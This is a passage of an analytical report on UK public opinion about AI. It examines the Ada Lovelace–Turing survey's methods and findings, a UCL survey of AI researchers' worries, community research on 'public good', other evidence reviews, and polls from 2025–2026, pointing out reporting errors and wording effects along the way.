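The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes tried to reach some of these missing people in the second wave of their national survey. The survey was part of Public Voices in AI, so it isn't an independent check on the AI review, but its report contains the detailed results that the review's summaries lack.

### Who answered the second Ada–Turing survey

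The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners invited 5,650 members of a National Centre for Social Research panel to take a survey. The centre had recruited the panel at random, whereas many web panels let people sign themselves up. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 UK residents took part. The response rate of 62% is high, but it excludes people who had earlier declined to join the panel. Most respondents answered online, and 222 answered by telephone because they didn't use the internet or preferred to talk.

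The team oversampled people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people. It compared nine survey companies and picked the one best able to reach these groups. The team wanted at least 380 respondents from each minority ethnic group and got 433 Asian respondents. But the panel had only 353 Black members, and 198 responded when the team invited them all. The AI review mainly criticises researchers, but this team wanted more Black respondents and couldn't find a panel with enough Black members. The companies that recruit panels and the funders who pay for them therefore share responsibility for fixing the problem.

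### Concern and benefit, use by use

Respondents separately rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI. Police facial recognition seemed beneficial to 91% and concerning to 39%. Those figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of respondents must hold both views. For driverless cars the figures were 45% and 75%, an overlap of at least 20%. Many people are therefore ambivalent about these uses, although Oman and Cannizzaro suspect that reports of an ambivalent public play down concern.

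Six of the eight uses had also appeared in the first wave, in 2022/23. Perceived benefit stayed roughly level, while concern rose for all six. Concern about using AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. The team calculated a net score by subtracting each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw. According to the report's summary, benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the first wave and for only three in the second: assessing cancer risk from scans, police facial recognition and assessing whether people will repay loans. But in the main text, welfare assessment already has a negative score in the first wave, which would make the earlier number four. The first wave left out Northern Ireland and surveyed different people, so the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the changes as signs of a trend, not proof.

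The oversampling revealed differences that an average would hide. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. The margin of error for the 198 Black respondents is about 7 points, so their 18-point gap with the public is unlikely to be due to chance. Black respondents were also more concerned about AI in welfare decisions (71%, compared with 59% of the public). Yet 80% of Black respondents and 80% of Asian respondents thought large language models such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public.

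Low income had a more consistent effect. In the team's regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant, people on low incomes had lower net scores for most uses. People with few digital skills were less concerned than average about large language models (38%, compared with 47%), but far fewer of them saw any benefit (41%, compared with 63%). Many of them may see little in the technology for themselves, so their lower concern does not necessarily mean they accept it.

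The survey also gives mixed evidence on whether knowledge makes people more favourable to AI. Graduates had lower net scores than non-graduates for most uses, but people who had heard of a particular use tended to have a higher net score for it. General education and familiarity with a particular use may well have opposite effects on attitudes.

### Whether the survey team's outlook affected the results

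The AI review mainly found that researchers tend to find a public that shares their own outlook on AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute is closer to the concerned critics than to the enthusiasts, as it criticises the UK government for delaying AI legislation, but it reported that very large majorities saw benefits in police facial recognition and cancer detection. It asked everyone about both benefit and concern for every use, which made the team's outlook less likely to affect the results.

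The survey asked about online harms that *may* have been AI-generated, and 61% of respondents had come across false information, 58% financial fraud and 58% deepfakes. For each kind of harm, at least a fifth of people were unsure whether AI was involved. The report still describes the results as high exposure to "AI-generated harms", although respondents could not have known that all of these harms were AI-generated.

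The report also contains errors that could spread if people quote them. Its summary says that 66% of Black people worry about false accusations from police facial recognition. The main text gives 62% for this worry and 66% for the worry that police will rely too much on the technology. An appendix table says that 66% of the public expect facial recognition to discriminate less than police officers do, but the main text gives that figure for those who expect it to be more accurate. The table seems to be missing the label for accuracy, so each later label is next to the figure for the option before it. These errors look accidental, and they show why Oman wants reviewers to check the original evidence.

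### Regulation and the 10% rise

Most respondents (88%) thought it important that the government or regulators, not only companies, could stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. Asked who should be most responsible for safe use, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop AI (people could pick both). Only 8% thought it was more important for an automated decision to be accurate than to be explained. Half of the public felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did.

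The survey may also be the origin of a figure that has since reached Parliament. The University of Sheffield's *Dr Susan Oman gives evidence on AI sovereignty* describes her appearance before the all-party parliamentary group on AI in May 2026. It credits Public Voices in AI with finding that public concern grew by 10% between 2023 and 2025, but gives no source. The Ada–Turing survey seems the most likely source because its waves were at about the right times. But its report discusses concern separately for each use of AI, and the one example in its text, welfare assessment, rose by 15 percentage points. The text does include a ten-point rise, from 62% to 72%, in the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The 10% could be an average across the six uses, or someone may have confused the two findings. Anyone citing a rise in concern would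 do better to name the use of AI and give both percentages.

### What AI researchers think

As part of the project, a team at University College London also surveyed people who build and study AI. The results first appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. In June 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5% of those emailed finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, of whom 81% were men and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. People with strong opinions about AI and society were probably more likely to reply.

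The researchers were much more hopeful than the public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of them saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw the two as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks, while 28% of the UK public saw more risks in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms, which suggests that knowing how AI works doesn't remove these worries.

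O'Donovan and colleagues also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, which the researchers present as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term dangers. The question can't fully support that conclusion, because someone who names misinformation as their greatest worry may also take human extinction seriously, and the team counted worries about alignment and control (4%) separately. O'Donovan's team criticise an earlier survey, by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. Each team chose a question that suited its view of which risks matter, much as the AI review would lead us to expect. The answers date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

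Two findings in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's report support Oman's case that developers should learn about the public. AI researchers tended to think the public lacked knowledge, and they wanted people involved once a technology is heading into use, but not earlier, when researchers decide what to build.

### Community research in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton

In *Making good*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, O'Keeffe (2025) asked people to explain in their own words what "public good" means and how AI fits with it. This approach was more open than a survey, in which researchers decide in advance which uses of AI to ask about. The study involved 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. Community researchers, who knew these places well, provided the spaces and relationships needed to include people whom AI research often misses. The participants deliberated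 together, and in a final workshop in March 2025 they helped the institute's staff develop a set of expectations for AI.

People with different backgrounds and politics largely agreed that the public good involves fairness, social connection, and services that let people live meaningful lives. They accepted that AI matters to the economy, but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They were unconvinced by programmes that start with an AI solution and then look for social problems to apply it to. They wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives, and expected AI to be used only where necessary and effective.

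The demand that AI be necessary is hard to detect in a survey like the Ada–Turing one. A respondent might rate an AI welfare tool as beneficial because it would be faster than the present system, but still prefer the government to hire more welfare officers. The survey would record only the first opinion. O’Keeffe makes a similar criticism of surveys that measure awareness or adoption, because they leave little room for what people want or need.

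Conversations with 47 people can't show how common any of these views are. Some of the expectations, such as the idea that AI should care for human and community needs, are so broad that hardly anyone would reject them, and they would give an official little help in choosing between two systems. O'Keeffe argues that place affects how people think about AI, but each area had so few participants that it is difficult to separate the effect of Belfast from that of the particular people who took part there.

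The survey gives some support to the argument about place. In Northern Ireland, 48% wanted an oversight committee with citizen involvement to be responsible for AI safety, compared with 30% in England. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people in Northern Ireland may know more about citizens' assemblies or trust other bodies less. Only 156 respondents lived in Northern Ireland and the team didn't test the difference for significance, but an 18-point gap is large enough to justify a proper study.

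### Where other reviews agree

Three other evidence reviews used different methods from the AI review. In October 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a rapid review of research by academics and others with different publics. O'Keeffe summarises the evidence as showing that people were optimistic about AI in science and some parts of healthcare, worried about automated decisions that affect their lives, and firmly in favour of regulation. The review is now mainly of historical interest because much of the research predates the wide use of chatbots.

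GovAI's review, by Dreksler and colleagues (2025), is broader and more recent. It reports that awareness and use of AI are rising unevenly across the public. Sentiment is mixed, and people's expectations about AI's effects "may lean somewhat towards concern". The systematic review by Biały and colleagues found that attitudes vary with the area of use.

All of these reviewers, whether their search methods were strict or loose, report that public views of AI are mixed or depend on what the AI is for. The Ada–Turing survey found the same with new data, and the 2020 data review had found it for trust in the organisations that hold people's data. The search method therefore can't be the main reason reviewers reach this conclusion. However, the reviews probably include many of the same surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

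It also does not refute the AI review's main result. If enthusiasts' studies exaggerated support and critics' studies exaggerated alarm, a reviewer who combined the two would still find mixed opinion overall.

The reviewers identify different gaps in who has been studied. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for deeper research across different publics, societies and jurisdictions, and GovAI warns against applying its findings to regions it covered less thoroughly. Both are partly concerned with which countries are covered, whereas Oman is more concerned with inequality within countries. *Making good* mentions both problems, but it cites the AI review for the lack of minority and excluded groups, so it isn't separate evidence of that gap.

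### UK opinion in late 2025 and 2026

Three recent UK polls found more people worried than hopeful, but by very different margins. ONS (2026) surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 or over in Great Britain. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI: the growing UK pushback*, used a poll of 2,055 UK adults taken in the same month. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, in *UK Compass*, surveyed 2,911 adults and ran focus groups.

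| Poll | Fieldwork | Negative answer | Positive answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 3–28 June 2026 | 38% more risks than benefits | 13% more benefits than risks | 43% equal, 5% don't know |
| Devlin and colleagues | 12–15 June 2026 | 52% more risks than benefits | 34% more benefits than risks | 14% |
| *UK Compass* | December 2025 | 69% concerned | 19% excited | 12% |

The first two polls took place in the same month and covered almost the same subject, yet the share of people who saw more risks than benefits differed by 14 points. The most likely reason is that the ONS let people say that risks and benefits were equal, and 43% did. In the other poll, only 14% gave any answer besides the two main ones. *UK Compass* asked about feelings rather than a balance of effects, and people can worry about something they expect to do more good than harm.

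Concern has risen, though it is uncertain by how much. In the ONS surveys, the share who saw more risks than benefits went from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. But the ONS shows respondents a definition of AI first, and in November 2024 it added self-driving vehicles to the examples. Driverless cars were the most worrying of the eight uses in the Ada–Turing survey, so the new example may explain some of the increase. Another ONS question allows a safer comparison because the definition was the same both times. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the share who saw more risks than benefits in its polling rose more slowly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52%.

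The King's poll also found that 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, most often because of worries about privacy and security. Yet 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether. This resembles the resignation that the 2020 data review described.

Recent figures on trust are even harder to compare because they measure trust in different things. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a poll for the innovation charity Nesta in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. In *UK Compass*, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. The ONS asked which tasks people would trust AI itself to do, and 32% chose none, 27% chose customer service and only 4% chose decision-making in government. Older people were generally more doubtful, but 29% of those aged 70 or over would trust AI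 with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of those aged 16 to 29.

Distrust of the government did not reduce the demand for laws. In *UK Compass*, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. The report presents the 85% as a continuation of the rise in the Ada–Turing figures from 62% to 72%, and says that question wording doesn't explain the increase. But the Ada–Turing team asked what would make people more comfortable with AI and let them choose several answers, while *UK Compass* asked people to choose between laws and guidelines. Both results show strong support for regulation, but they don't form a single trend.

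*UK Compass* also complicates the idea that including more people from minority groups would reveal more concern. It found that 30% of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI and 31% trusted the government on it, compared with 17% and 16% of White British respondents. In the Ada–Turing survey, Black and Asian people were likewise keener on large language models, but much more worried about facial recognition in policing. A poll that asked only about AI in general would pick up their enthusiasm but miss that concern.
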